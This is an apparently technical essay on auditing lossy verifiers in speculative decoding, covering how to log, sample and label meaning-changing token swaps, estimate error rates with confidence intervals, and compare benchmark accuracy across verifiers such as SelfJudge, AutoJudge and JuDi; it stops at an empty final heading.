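In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested whether models detect a changed word in a task they have to carry out. They altered 50 programming problems from the website LeetCode by replacing one decisive word at a time, for example "max" with "min", in up to ten steps. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote programs for the altered problems, and the researchers ran those programs on the original tests. A program that still passed had probably solved the original problem.

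When the function kept its descriptive name, 46% of the programs still passed, so only 54% showed any effect of the change. Replacing the name with a neutral one lowered the pass rate to 34%. A function name that describes the original task apparently leads models to write a familiar solution, even when the instructions describe a different task. The versions of the models that reason before answering did no better.

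Both figures are rough. Between 8% and 15% of the problems went unsolved before any edit, so some of the 54% would have failed anyway. Conversely, some altered problems may still have been compatible with the old tests, so a program could pass those tests and also solve the altered problem correctly.

This experiment tested solvers, not judges, and a model that sees both versions side by side can spot the changed word much more easily than one that sees only the altered problem. The models are also now well over a year old. Still, the experiment shows that a model can process a decisive word and answer as if it weren't there. It also suggests that judge tests could usefully include edits that leave a nearby heading or variable name matching the original meaning.

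### A worked test set

This set has 12 pairs, from two edits at each of six places. All the sentences and verdicts are invented, and the judge's mistakes are in bold.

| Type | Original | Harmless edit | Verdict | Harmful edit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | The trial began in March | "started" | Same | "ended" | Different |
| Synonym | The firm purchased the warehouse | "bought" | Same | "leased" | Different |
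| Formatting | `area = 3*4` | `3 *4` | Same | `3**4` | **Same** |
| Formatting | The crate weighs 1250 kg | "1,250" | Same | "1.250" | Different |
| Article | Drought was a cause of the decline | "one" | **Different** | "the" | **Same** |
| Article | One firm broke the rule, and the court fined the firm | "that" | Same | "a" | **Same** |

The formatting edits in each pair match exactly, because both insert one character at the same place. In Python, the extra space in `3 *4` has no effect, while the extra asterisk in `3**4` changes 3 times 4 into 3 to the power of 4, or 81. In English notation, the comma leaves the weight of the crate unchanged, while the full stop reduces it to 1.25 kilograms.

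The judge rejected one of the six harmless edits, a false-rejection rate of 17%, and accepted three of the six harmful ones, a false-acceptance rate of 50%. It was right on 8 of the 12 pairs. By that overall score, it looks only slightly better than a judge that always answered "same", which would be right on 6.

Another way to score the test is to count the places where the judge got both edits right. This judge did so at three of the six places. A judge that always gave the same answer would score zero, and one that guessed at random would average 1.5.

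The judge caught both harmful synonym swaps but missed both harmful article swaps, so its false-acceptance rate depends on the mix of edits. If the swaps in real use are mostly articles and punctuation, as in SelfJudge's list for general reasoning, a test set full of synonyms would make this judge look much safer than it is.

Twelve pairs are enough to try out the procedure but not to measure a judge. Three errors in six are compatible with a true false-acceptance rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Narrowing that to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 harmful edits. Showing each pair in both orders, with two wordings and two runs of each, would produce 96 verdicts. The extra verdicts would show how consistent the judge is, but they can't replace new examples because they would still come from only six places.

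## Auditing the swaps a verifier really accepts

Planted edits test a judge on changes that the auditor chose. They can't show which swaps a verifier accepts in daily use, or what share of those are wrong. That takes an audit of real output:

1. Log every swap that the verifier accepted and the exact rule would have rejected.
2. Log the swaps that both of them rejected.
3. Sort both lists by type and draw a sample from each type.
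4. Have two people label each sampled swap against a written standard, without seeing the verifier's verdict or each other's labels.
5. Settle the disputes, and report how often the two people agreed before that.
6. Weight the results back to the full log and calculate the error rates.

### Logging the swaps

At temperature zero, the swaps in step 1 are easy to find because they are the drafted tokens that the decoder kept even though they weren't the target model's first choice. Sampling makes this harder, because the exact rule also accepts some of the tokens that the draft model overrates. In the "It's" example, the exact rule would have accepted half of the "It's" tokens that the verifier accepts. To identify the real swaps, the decoder should draw the exact rule's random number for every token, including those the verifier accepts. If the rule would have rejected the token, the decoder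 should also draw the replacement that the rule would have used, since that is the original token in the comparison.

Each record should include the prompt, the text before the swap, both tokens, both models' probabilities, the verifier's score and the text that followed. The log contains only one version of each response. To get the other, the auditor restores the original token if the swap was accepted, or inserts the drafted token if it was rejected, and generates new text from there. The logged text may contain further accepted swaps, so for a clean comparison the target model alone should generate both continuations. The log should omit drafted tokens that come after a rejection, because the decoder discards them regardless of the verifier's score.

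An auditor who samples only accepted swaps can't calculate the false-acceptance rate. That rate is the share of all meaning-changing swaps that the verifier accepted, so the auditor also needs to count the meaning-changing swaps it rejected.

### Sampling by type

Line breaks and indentation made up about three-quarters of the code swaps on SelfJudge's list, and common swaps like these would also crowd out rare ones in a plain random sample. If numbers and operators make up 1% of accepted swaps, a random sample of 200 contains two of them on average, and 13% of samples contain none. Sorting the log by type and sampling each type separately (stratified sampling) guarantees enough of the rare ones.

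A program can sort the swaps using the two tokens and a little context, but it shouldn't label whether they change the meaning, even for apparent synonyms. *Synonymy = Translational Equivalence* (2020) describes a test of 77 sentence pairs, each differing only in one word that was swapped for a synonym listed in a dictionary database. Two native speakers judged that the meaning had changed in 82% of the pairs. The researchers had picked sentences in which they suspected a wrong dictionary sense, so 82% is far above the normal rate, but those are the cases that a synonym list would get wrong.

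### Writing the standard and hiding the verdict

*ProLex* (2024), a benchmark for replacing words in learners' English, has a written standard that auditors can adapt. A substitute must preserve the meaning of the sentence, follow common usage and be grammatical. But it also passes if the original word merely entails it, so "rely on" can replace "trust". That is too lenient for an audit, because "Drought was the cause" entails "Drought was a cause", and the change from "the" to "a" would pass. Under the same-meaning standard, the instructions could read:

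> Compare the two versions from the marked word to the end of the response. Answer "same" if both versions make the same claims, and "changed" if not. Ignore layout, style and tone. A different number, unit, scope, duty or degree of certainty is a change, even if the final answer is right. If the text later corrects the change, answer "changed" and tick "corrected later". If you can't tell, say so.

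The audit question should be whether a swap changes the meaning, not how similar the two texts are. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share many words, even if the meanings differ. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues highlighted the changed word because they thought people comparing two long documents might ignore the details.

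Context also affects how people rate a swap. Hauser and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, whether word replacements preserved meaning. Replacements from PWWS, the attack that uses dictionary synonyms, averaged 3.83 when people saw only the two words and 2.70 when they saw the surrounding text. Many of the synonyms matched the wrong sense of the word, which people could tell only from the context.

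Annotators shouldn't know what the verifier decided. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks a language-model judge against human labels, but lists as a weakness that the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which biases people towards agreeing with it. Mixing accepted and rejected swaps in one batch and shuffling the order of the two versions prevents annotators from guessing the verifier's decision.

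### How well people agree

How entailment is defined affects how often annotators agree. Turney and Mohammad (2014), in *Experiments with Three Approaches to Recognizing Lexical Entailment*, each labelled 100 word pairs for whether one word entails the other. They agreed on 89% of the pairs when entailment meant that one word could replace the other in a sentence, and on 81% when it meant a looser relation between the two meanings. The task was easier on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with edited versions, where five people labelled each review's opinion of the food and the service. Klein calculated that in 90% to 91% of cases, one person's labels matched the majority of the other four on whether an opinion had changed.

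Some swaps have no single right answer. For *Swords*, Lee, Donahue and colleagues (2021) asked up to ten people whether they would use a given substitute if they were the author. For "straightforward" in "her straightforward honesty", eight of ten accepted "sincere", seven accepted "candid" and five accepted "blunt". Two people picked at random from the ten would agree 64% of the time on "sincere" but only 44% of the time on "blunt". The *Swords* annotators also rejected 75.7% of the substitutes that annotators for an earlier benchmark had suggested when told not to change the meaning. Some of these rejections come from the stricter question, since an author can dislike a word that means the same. An audit should therefore use a different question, but still expect people to disagree.

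Raw agreement looks high whenever most swaps are harmless. Klein's two language-model judges illustrate this, and the arithmetic is the same for people. Of 1,561 edited biographies, both judges accepted 1,451, both rejected 44, and they split on 66. They agreed on 95.8%. But two judges who accepted at those rates at random would agree on 90.6%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

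κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.958 − 0.906) / (1 − 0.906) ≈ 0.55

A plainer figure is also worth reporting. At least one judge rejected 110 edits, and they agreed on only 44 of those.

The two annotators can discuss the swaps they dispute, and if they still disagree, a third person can decide. The agreement figures should use the labels from before the discussion. The third person should also label a random tenth of the undisputed swaps, because two people can agree by luck. If 30% of people would call a swap harmless, two annotators will both do so 9% of the time. An auditor can't drop disputed swaps, as researchers who plant edits can, because the verifier really made those decisions. If some disputes remain, the auditor should calculate the error rates twice, counting the disputed swaps once as harmless and once as harmful.

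### When the reference labels are wrong

Some auditors will judge swaps by whether the final answer changes instead of using annotators. But when Sun and colleagues ran AutoJudge's labelling four times, only 25.4% of tokens kept a consistent label. That figure probably covers only tokens that at least one run marked as important, because if 90% of all tokens are unimportant, even random labels in that proportion would match across all four runs 66% of the time. Whichever tokens it covers, a single run is a poor guide to which swaps do damage.

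The remedy is to regenerate the answer many times from both the original token and its replacement. Suppose the model reaches the expected answer in 17 of 20 runs from the original token and in 11 of 20 after the swap. Judging by a single run after the swap would label it harmful 45% of the time, but the original token also fails in 15% of runs, so the swap accounts for only 30 percentage points. That estimate is still rough with 20 runs per token, so borderline swaps need more runs. If a response contains code, running both versions on the same inputs avoids most of this noise.

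Human labels can also hide a verifier's errors. If annotators mark a mistake and every token after it as wrong, as they did for Judge Decoding, a verifier that misses the mistake itself can still score well. Suppose a 100-token answer goes wrong at token 41, so that 60 tokens are labeled wrong. A verifier that accepts token 41 and rejects the other 59 has a false-acceptance rate of only 1.7%, even though it missed the token that introduced the error. Annotators should mark that token separately from the tokens that follow it.

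Language models haven't solved this. Sun and colleagues had Qwen3-Max mark the errors in 2,000 wrong answers to grade-school maths problems, for about $10. A classifier trained on those labels did worse than one trained on AutoJudge's labels in the settings where accuracy matters most. In one published example, a runner's total for four days should be 12 miles, but the answer gives 18. Sun and colleagues had told the model to mark only tokens that introduce an error, but it marked the first 18 and every repeat of it, and left the wrong final answer unmarked.

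Careful annotators also make mistakes, and these can outnumber the verifier's errors when those errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 accepted swaps change the meaning. If annotators catch all 10 but wrongly mark 2% of the other 990 as changed, they report about 30 errors, and about 20 of those are their own mistakes. Rechecking every "changed" label fixes this, but rechecking only those labels can only lower the measured error rate, so the auditor should also recheck a similar number of "same" labels.

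### From labels to error rates

Here is an invented audit of 12,000 swaps, all of which the exact rule would have rejected. The last column multiplies the share of labelled swaps that changed the meaning by the number in the log:

| Verdict | Type of swap | In the log | Labelled | Changed meaning | Estimate for the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Layout and punctuation | 8,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
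| Accepted | Nouns, verbs and adjectives | 1,500 | 200 | 6 | 45 |
| Accepted | Articles, determiners and modal verbs | 400 | 200 | 20 | 40 |
| Accepted | Numbers, units and operators | 100 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Rejected | Layout and punctuation | 800 | 100 | 5 | 40 |
| Rejected | Nouns, verbs and adjectives | 700 | 100 | 40 | 280 |
| Rejected | Articles, determiners and modal verbs | 300 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
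| Rejected | Numbers, units and operators | 200 | 100 | 90 | 180 |

The verifier accepted an estimated 115 meaning-changing swaps and rejected 650. It also accepted 9,885 harmless swaps and rejected 1,350. The three main figures are:

- **False-acceptance rate:** 115 / (115 + 650) = 15.0%
- **False-rejection rate:** 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,885) = 12.0%
- **Share of accepted swaps that are wrong:** 115 / 10,000 = 1.15%

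Without the weighting, the last figure would be 56 out of 700, or 8%, because the sample deliberately oversamples risky swaps. The error rate also varies widely by type of swap. Of the accepted swaps that changed a number, unit or operator, 30% were wrong.

Each rate needs a confidence interval. For a simple share *s* out of *n* labels, the Wilson interval works well even when errors are rare (*z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence):

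[*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* · √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The 6 errors among 200 nouns, verbs and adjectives give an interval from 1.4% to 6.4%.

To find a 95% interval for the estimated total of 115, the auditor adds up the variances for each type of swap. Each variance is *N*² · *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* · (1 − *n*/*N*), where *N* is the number of swaps of that type in the log. The square root of the sum is about 18, which gives an interval of roughly 80 to 150. This interval is too narrow because the layout swaps add nothing to the variance. The annotators found no errors in the 200 they labeled, but the rest of the 8,000 could still include some.

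When a sample of *n* labels contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/*n*. The limit is the error rate *x* that would produce *n* clean labels only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *x*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *x* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 200 clean labels, the limit is 1.5%, or 120 of the 8,000 layout swaps. That many errors would double the estimated number of wrong acceptances and raise the false-acceptance rate from 15% to 27%. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of layout swaps are wrong would take about 3,000 clean labels.

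These formulas treat swaps as independent, but several swaps may come from the same response and share its difficulties. The usual solution is a cluster bootstrap. The auditor draws whole responses at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample, then recalculates the rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. The 3/*n* rule is still needed when the original sample has no errors, because every redrawn sample will have none either.

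### The same judge on a different mix

The share of accepted swaps that are wrong depends on how many bad ones the verifier encounters. If *b* is the share of swaps that change the meaning, *F* the false-acceptance rate and *R* the false-rejection rate, then:

share of accepted swaps that are wrong = *bF* / [*bF* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *R*)]

Klein tested two language models on CEBaB, a set of reviews that people had rewritten to change the opinion of either the food or the service. The models judged 529 pairs of original and edited reviews. In 89 pairs (17%), the edit had failed to change the intended opinion, according to most of the five annotators. Klein's rule accepted an edit only if both models did. It rejected 84% of the failed edits and accepted 50% of the good ones, and 94% of the edits it accepted were good.

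The 94% follows from the other figures. The rule accepted 50% of the 440 good edits, or 220, and 16% of the 89 failed ones, or about 14. That makes 220 correct pairs out of 234. With other mixes, the same two judges would produce very different results:

| Share of edits that are bad | Good edits accepted, per 1,000 | Bad edits accepted, per 1,000 | Accepted edits that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
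| 2% | 490 | 3 | 0.6% |
| 17%, as in Klein's test | 416 | 27 | 6.1% |
| 50% | 250 | 80 | 24.2% |

Klein deliberately included extra failed edits, so the 94% doesn't describe ordinary use of these judges. The 16% is based on 89 failed edits, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 25%. The 16% also may not apply to swaps, because with a failed edit the judges should notice that an opinion *stayed the same*. When Klein planted minor changes of fact in other texts, the rule accepted 52% to 88% of them, partly because it is designed to allow minor changes.

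### Letting a judge label a larger sample

Hand labels are expensive, so an auditor may want to label thousands of accepted swaps with a prompted judge and then correct for the judge's known errors. The usual method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

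Let θ be the true share of swaps that change the meaning, and let *F* and *R* now be the judge's own error rates. The judge flags 1 − *F* of the changed swaps and, by mistake, *R* of the harmless ones. The share it flags is therefore *f* = θ(1 − *F*) + (1 − θ)*R*. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (*f* − *R*) / (1 − *F* − *R*)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to a judge of whether pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers were similar. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly called 3 of 94 other pairs similar. Suppose a judge had the same error rates when flagging swaps as changed. Then *F* is 12.9% and *R* is 3.2%. If it flags 5% of 10,000 accepted swaps, the corrected share is (0.050 − 0.032)/0.840, or about 2%. If it flags 3%, the result is negative, and the auditor has to report zero.

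This estimate looks more precise than it is. Its variance is approximately:

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² · *R*(1 − *R*)/*m*₀ + θ² · *F*(1 − *F*)/*m*₁] / (1 − *F* − *R*)²

Here *n* is the number of swaps the judge labelled, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless and changed swaps in the hand-labelled set. When θ is near 2%, almost all the variance comes from the term with *R*, so the precision of the estimate depends mostly on how accurately the auditor knows the judge's false-alarm rate. With only 94 harmless examples, Lee, Zeng and colleagues' interval, which includes small-sample adjustments, runs from 0% to 5.6%.

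Labelling 164 accepted swaps by hand, without a judge, would do about as well. If 3 of them were wrong, the Wilson interval would be 0.6% to 5.2%. When errors are rare, a judge saves labels under this method only if its false alarms are clearly rarer than the errors.

A judge can still help by sorting the swaps. In this example, people could check all 500 flagged swaps and a random 300 of the other 9,500. Suppose they confirm 190 of the flagged ones and find no errors among the 300. The true share is then at least 1.9% and, by the 3/*n* rule, probably no more than 2.9%. This takes 800 labels but requires no assumption about the judge's error rates.

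The correction can also fail. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from three labelled examples for a film catalogue, and three of the four corrected figures fell below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that any mistake in the assumed error rates has a larger effect on the result as 1 − *F* − *R* shrinks. If 1 − *F* − *R* is 0.1, a mistake of one percentage point in *R* shifts the result by about ten points.

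Fiedler warns especially against measuring a judge's errors on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. On biology questions, one judge's value of 1 − *F* − *R* was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison on these questions, the corrected estimates ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. An auditor comparing two verifiers should therefore measure the judge's errors separately on the swaps that each verifier accepts. The auditor should also measure them separately for each type of swap, since a judge that handles synonyms well may miss changed articles.

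Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, performed better in simulations. It starts from the error rate in the hand-labelled sample and adjusts it by how much more often the judge flags swaps in the full log than in that sample. Suppose people find that 2% of the hand-labelled swaps changed the meaning, and the judge flags 4% of that sample and 5% of the full log. PPI++ then adds part of the one-point difference to the 2%, choosing the fraction that minimises the variance. Lee, Zeng and colleagues point out that such methods can be biased if the hand-labelled sample differs in kind from the larger one. Drawing the hand-labelled sample at random from the same log avoids that problem.

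### How errors add up over a response

A small error rate per swap can mean a large one per response. If a share *w* of accepted swaps is wrong and the errors are independent, a response with *k* accepted swaps contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *w*)^*k*. With *w* = 1% and 30 swaps, that is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%:

| Accepted swaps that are wrong | 10 swaps | 30 swaps | 100 swaps |
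|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 78.5% | 99.4% |

Responses differ in how many swaps they contain, so the auditor should apply the formula to each logged response and average the results. If half the responses had 60 swaps and the other half had none, the average would still be 30 swaps per response, but only 23% of responses would contain an error.

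Independence is a strong assumption, because one wrong token can lead the verifier to accept others that fit with it. The average number of errors is the same whether or not errors are independent. With a 1% error rate and 30 swaps per response, the average is 0.3 errors per response, so at most 30% of responses can contain an error. If errors always came in groups of three, at most 10% could. Annotators can measure the share of responses with errors directly by labeling every accepted swap in a random sample.

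Hauser and colleagues applied the same reasoning to attacks that change several words. Only 24% of TextFooler's single-word changes received an average human score above 5 out of 7 for preserving meaning. Assuming independence, the researchers estimated that about 4% of its successful attacks consisted entirely of such changes. They expected the true share of meaning-preserving attacks to be even lower, because changes that readers accept separately may together alter the meaning of the sentence.

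## Checking whole answers and setting the threshold

Papers on relaxed decoding seldom report false acceptances. Instead, researchers run the decoder on a benchmark and count how many final answers are right. A program can grade thousands of answers in minutes, whereas people have to label swaps one at a time. Many users also care mainly about the answer. Yoon and colleagues plot how well their classifier separates acceptable tokens from unacceptable ones, but the labels come from their own likelihood score. If both the score and the classifier wrongly accept a changed month, the plot counts that as a success.

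### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy captures the combined effect of all the accepted swaps in a response, which labels for single swaps can't do. But a harmful swap lowers accuracy only by turning a right answer into a wrong one. It goes uncounted if:

- later text repairs it, as in the example about the capital of France
- the wrong step still leads to the right answer, as with the hiker who "must finish in 3 miles"
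- the error is in a part of the response that nobody grades, such as the reasoning behind a multiple-choice answer
- the answer was wrong to begin with

The last case is common on hard benchmarks. With exact speculative decoding, Llama-3.1-8B solved 227 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, so damaging the other 273 responses could not lower its score.

A verifier can therefore make many errors without a visible drop in accuracy. In the earlier example of 30 accepted swaps per response and a 1% error rate, about 26% of responses contained an error. If the error makes a right answer wrong in one in 20 of those responses, accuracy falls by 1.3 points. That drop is too small to detect reliably on a benchmark the size of GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions.

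One of Yoon and colleagues' tests covers the whole text. It used a small entailment classifier to score summaries of news articles, counting the sentences that the article supported and subtracting those that it contradicted. The score fell from 64.6 to 63.9 at SelfJudge's faster setting and rose to 65.5 at its stricter one. A changed date affects this score only if the classifier detects it, so the classifier needs the same planted-edit test as any other judge.

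### Which losses exceed the noise

Here are Yoon and colleagues' results for the Llama models, with SelfJudge at the threshold that gave the best F1 score:

| Benchmark | Questions | Exact rule | SelfJudge | Change in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 80.7% | 80.5% | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 45.4% | 42.2% | −3.2 | 3.1 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 65.0% | 62.7% | −2.3 | 0.6 |

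The standard error is the typical size of a change that chance alone would produce. For accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ on *n* questions, it is roughly √(*a*₁(1 − *a*₁)/*n* + *a*₂(1 − *a*₂)/*n*). Chance rarely produces a change larger than two standard errors.

Only the MMLU loss passes that test, at four standard errors. GSM8K shows no apparent loss, but the result is compatible with a loss or a gain of about 3 points. The MATH-500 loss is the largest of the three but is only about one standard error.

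The swaps also damaged more responses than the MMLU loss suggests, because a response with ruined reasoning still has a one-in-four chance of picking the right option. If every damaged response became a random guess, accuracy on those responses would drop from 65% to 25%. A 2.3-point drop in the overall score would then mean that the swaps had damaged about 6% of responses.

Yoon and colleagues report a smaller average loss of 1.0 point in their introduction. That average includes the uncertain 1.4-point gain on LiveCodeBench. The average loss over the other four benchmarks is 1.6 points.

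The best evidence for SelfJudge is a comparison with AutoJudge at nearly equal accepted length. On MMLU, SelfJudge's stricter setting accepted 5.14 tokens per check and scored 64.4%, while AutoJudge's faster setting accepted 5.15 and scored 63.1%. The difference in scores is about 2.3 standard errors.

These standard errors treat the two runs as independent samples, although both runs answered the same questions. A paired comparison is more sensitive. It subtracts the number of questions that went from wrong to right from the number that went from right to wrong, then divides by the square root of their total. SelfJudge's net loss on MATH-500 was 16 questions. If it lost 16 right answers and gained none, the result is 16/√16, or 4 standard errors, which is clear evidence of damage. If it lost 66 and gained 50, the result is 16/√116, or about 1.5.

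Anyone who runs both decoders can count these changes. The counts also show whether a verifier breaks 50 answers and accidentally fixes 50 others, or changes none. Running the exact decoder twice shows how many answers change because of rounding alone.

Pairing also reduces the number of questions needed. At 80% accuracy, an unpaired test needs about 13,000 questions for a one-point loss to equal two standard errors. If only 5% of answers switch between right and wrong, a paired test needs about 2,000.

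Accuracies from different papers aren't comparable at this level of detail. With exact speculative decoding, Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.7% on GSM8K in Yoon and colleagues' tests. Sun and colleagues report 82.5% for the same model in their speed tests and 87.75% on the 400 questions in their main tests. Differences in prompts, grading and choice of questions can easily change accuracy more than a verifier does.

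### Errors in the speed results

In their main results, Yoon and colleagues report MMLU accuracies of 65.0% for the exact rule, 64.6% for AutoJudge and 62.7% for SelfJudge, but their speed table gives 64.6%, 64.5% and 63.9%. These second figures are identical to the summarisation scores for the same methods, so someone probably copied the wrong column. As a result, SelfJudge's accuracy loss appears to be 0.7 points instead of 2.3 in the table where readers are most likely to weigh it against the 46% gain in speed.

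The reported speeds are also suspicious. SelfJudge raised the accepted length on MMLU by 46.3%, from 4.36 to 6.38 tokens, and the reported speed also rose by 46.3%, from 61.13 to 89.45 tokens per second. Every other speed result in the paper, including those for a 70-billion-parameter target model, is proportional to the accepted length to within 0.02%. Timed runs rarely agree that closely, so the speeds may have been calculated rather than measured.

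Longer accepted drafts don't always save much time. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* tested AutoJudge with the same pair of Llama models. At the most lenient setting, the accepted length on MATH rose by 49%, but speed rose by only 7%. Developers should therefore measure decoding speed as well as accepted length.

### Harder problems and unfamiliar tasks

A verifier that does no visible harm on easy problems may do more harm on hard ones. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (July 2026) tests for this effect in SpecCascade, which uses no judge. It accepts any drafted token whose probability under the target model is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

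SpecCascade is fairly compared with a target model that samples from the same set of allowed tokens. Suppose the set contains only "4" and "6", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 under the target model and 0.2 and 0.8 under the draft model. Sampling from this set with the target model's probabilities produces "6" a third of the time, but SpecCascade produces it 80% of the time because it accepts whatever the draft model proposes from the set. The difference matters less on easy problems, where the two models agree more often.

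SpecCascade scored 0.38 points below this baseline on GSM8K and 6.67 points below it on AIME, a mathematics competition with much harder questions. It is plausible that the gap grows with difficulty, but the evidence is weak. The gap is five questions on GSM8K and would be two on a typical AIME test set of 30. On MATH, which lies between them in difficulty, the average gap was 0.9 points with one pair of models and 0.2 with another.

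The same study offers stronger evidence about trained judges. The researchers trained one AutoJudge classifier on maths and code, then used it on four benchmarks with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen target model and a 0.5-billion-parameter draft model. Each cell gives the accuracy, with the tokens accepted per check in brackets:

| Threshold | MATH | MBPP+ (code) | INCLUDE (multilingual questions) | BFCL (tool calls) |
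|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 76.5% (7.98) | 75.8% (5.47) | 68.2% (3.40) | 88.2% (8.73) |
| 0.2 | 85.8% (9.22) | 76.2% (5.89) | 60.5% (4.11) | 84.5% (8.79) |
| 0.4 | 82.8% (9.71) | 73.5% (5.93) | 60.0% (4.84) | 78.5% (8.65) |
| 0.6 | 75.4% (10.34) | 70.1% (6.22) | 50.0% (6.69) | 66.0% (8.95) |
| 0.8 | 65.2% (10.84) | 60.6% (8.32) | 38.6% (9.07) | 47.0% (9.65) |

A developer who tested only on MATH would favor a threshold of 0.4, which accepts 22% more tokens and raises the score by 6 points. On tool calls, the same threshold lowers the score by almost 10 points without any savings.

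The gain on MATH is too large to be noise, but a tiny draft model is unlikely to supply mathematical knowledge that the target model lacks. The swaps may instead have helped responses finish in time or put the answer where the grader checks for it. Reading the newly correct responses would show whether this happened.

Tool calls are fragile because often no later text corrects a mistake. In one of the study's SpecCascade examples, the draft model wrote `x^2` where the target model wrote `x**2`. Both mean "x squared" to a mathematician, but in Python `^` is a different operation, and the benchmark requires `x**2`. This swap occurred 14 times across the runs.

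A threshold doesn't transfer between models either. With the smaller Llama pair, a threshold of 0.2 raised accuracy on MATH by 3 points but cut accuracy on tool calls from 80.5% to 53.0%. The researchers point out that the classifier's labels came from the Qwen target model.

The mix of training data also had a large effect on maths scores. Averaged over four thresholds, the classifier trained mostly on maths scored 83.10% on MATH. The one trained mostly on code scored 64.45%, though it also accepted more tokens per check (10.55 against 8.62).

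Tool calls allow a fairer comparison. At its strictest setting, the classifier trained mostly on code accepted 8.70 tokens and scored 76.0%. The classifier trained mostly on maths accepted slightly more, 8.84 to 8.94 tokens, and scored 87.5% to 88.5%, so leniency can't explain the gap. But each setting had only one run, and some results are erratic. On MATH, loosening the threshold of the classifier trained mostly on code from 0.6 to 0.8 raised its accuracy from 52.8% to 68.0%. Results at two thresholds are therefore a poor guide to the result at a threshold between them.

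Bachmann and colleagues saw the HumanEval score fall from 86.6% to 80.4% without coding examples. This is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because the difference is only ten problems, or about 1.5 standard errors.

JuDi uses no training data, so harder problems can't fall outside what it was trained on. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, Sun and colleagues found that JuDi raised the accepted length from 13.93 to 32.02 with the smaller Llama pair, while accuracy fell by less than a point. With the larger pair, accepted length rose from 13.18 to 26.67 and accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. An AutoJudge classifier trained only on GSM8K lost about as much accuracy as simple top-k acceptance.

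This supports using JuDi on unfamiliar tasks, but Sun and colleagues' general-knowledge test had only 100 questions, so the difference between two methods has a standard error of up to 7 points. JuDi's stable accuracy also doesn't rule out changes in meaning, such as the wrong month in the bridge example.

### False positives and drift from the target distribution

When the system samples its text, a verifier's mistakes also change how often each token appears. *Speeding up Speculative Decoding via Approximate Verification* (Zhong, Teku and Tandon, 2025) derives a formula for this change. Its system, SPRINTER, uses a tiny classifier that takes the draft model's signals as input, and SPRINTER runs the target model only when the classifier rejects a token.

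A token is a false positive here if the draft model finds it more probable than the target model does and the classifier accepts it anyway. The definition ignores meaning. If the classifier accepts a share η of these overrated tokens, the system outputs token x with probability:

(1 − η) · *p*(x) + η · *q*(x)

For an overrated token, the draft model proposes x with probability *q*(x). The classifier accepts a share η of these proposals, which contributes η · *q*(x). It passes the rest to the exact rule, which accepts them with probability *p*(x)/*q*(x) and so contributes (1 − η) · *p*(x).

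For any other token, the system keeps every proposal, because the exact rule accepts whatever the classifier rejects, and these proposals contribute *q*(x). Under the exact rule alone, replacements would add *p*(x) − *q*(x), but rejections now happen 1 − η times as often, so replacements add (1 − η) · (*p*(x) − *q*(x)). The sum is again the formula above.

The drift from the target distribution is therefore η times the total variation distance between the two models, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of tokens. In the "It's" example, this distance is 0.3, so a false-positive rate of 20% produces a drift of 0.06 and raises the probability of "It's" from 0.30 to 0.36.

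The formula assumes the same false-positive rate for every overrated token. Suppose the draft model overrates one token by 0.30 and another by 0.02. A classifier that accepts only one of them causes a drift of 0.30 if it accepts the first and 0.02 if it accepts the second. A developer can find the actual drift at a position by adding up *q*(x) − *p*(x) over the overrated tokens that the verifier accepts.

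The guarantee also covers only a single position, and drift can accumulate over an answer. With a false-positive rate of 5% and a distance of 0.1, drift is limited to 0.005 per token. After 200 tokens the limit reaches 1, which guarantees nothing. Drift is a poor measure of change in meaning, because a verifier that accepted only perfect synonyms would still cause it.

Zhong and colleagues also work out how many tokens a verifier accepts on average before its first rejection. Suppose a draft starts with *r* acceptable tokens and everything after them is unacceptable. If the verifier accepts each acceptable token with probability *t* and each unacceptable one with probability η, the average is:

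(*t* + *t*² + … + *t*^*r*) + *t*^*r* · η/(1 − η)

Given five acceptable tokens, a verifier that rejects 5% of acceptable tokens and never accepts an unacceptable one keeps 4.30 tokens on average. A verifier that rejects 10% of acceptable tokens and accepts half of the unacceptable ones keeps 4.28, so accepted length can't show which verifier is safe.

### Choosing the threshold

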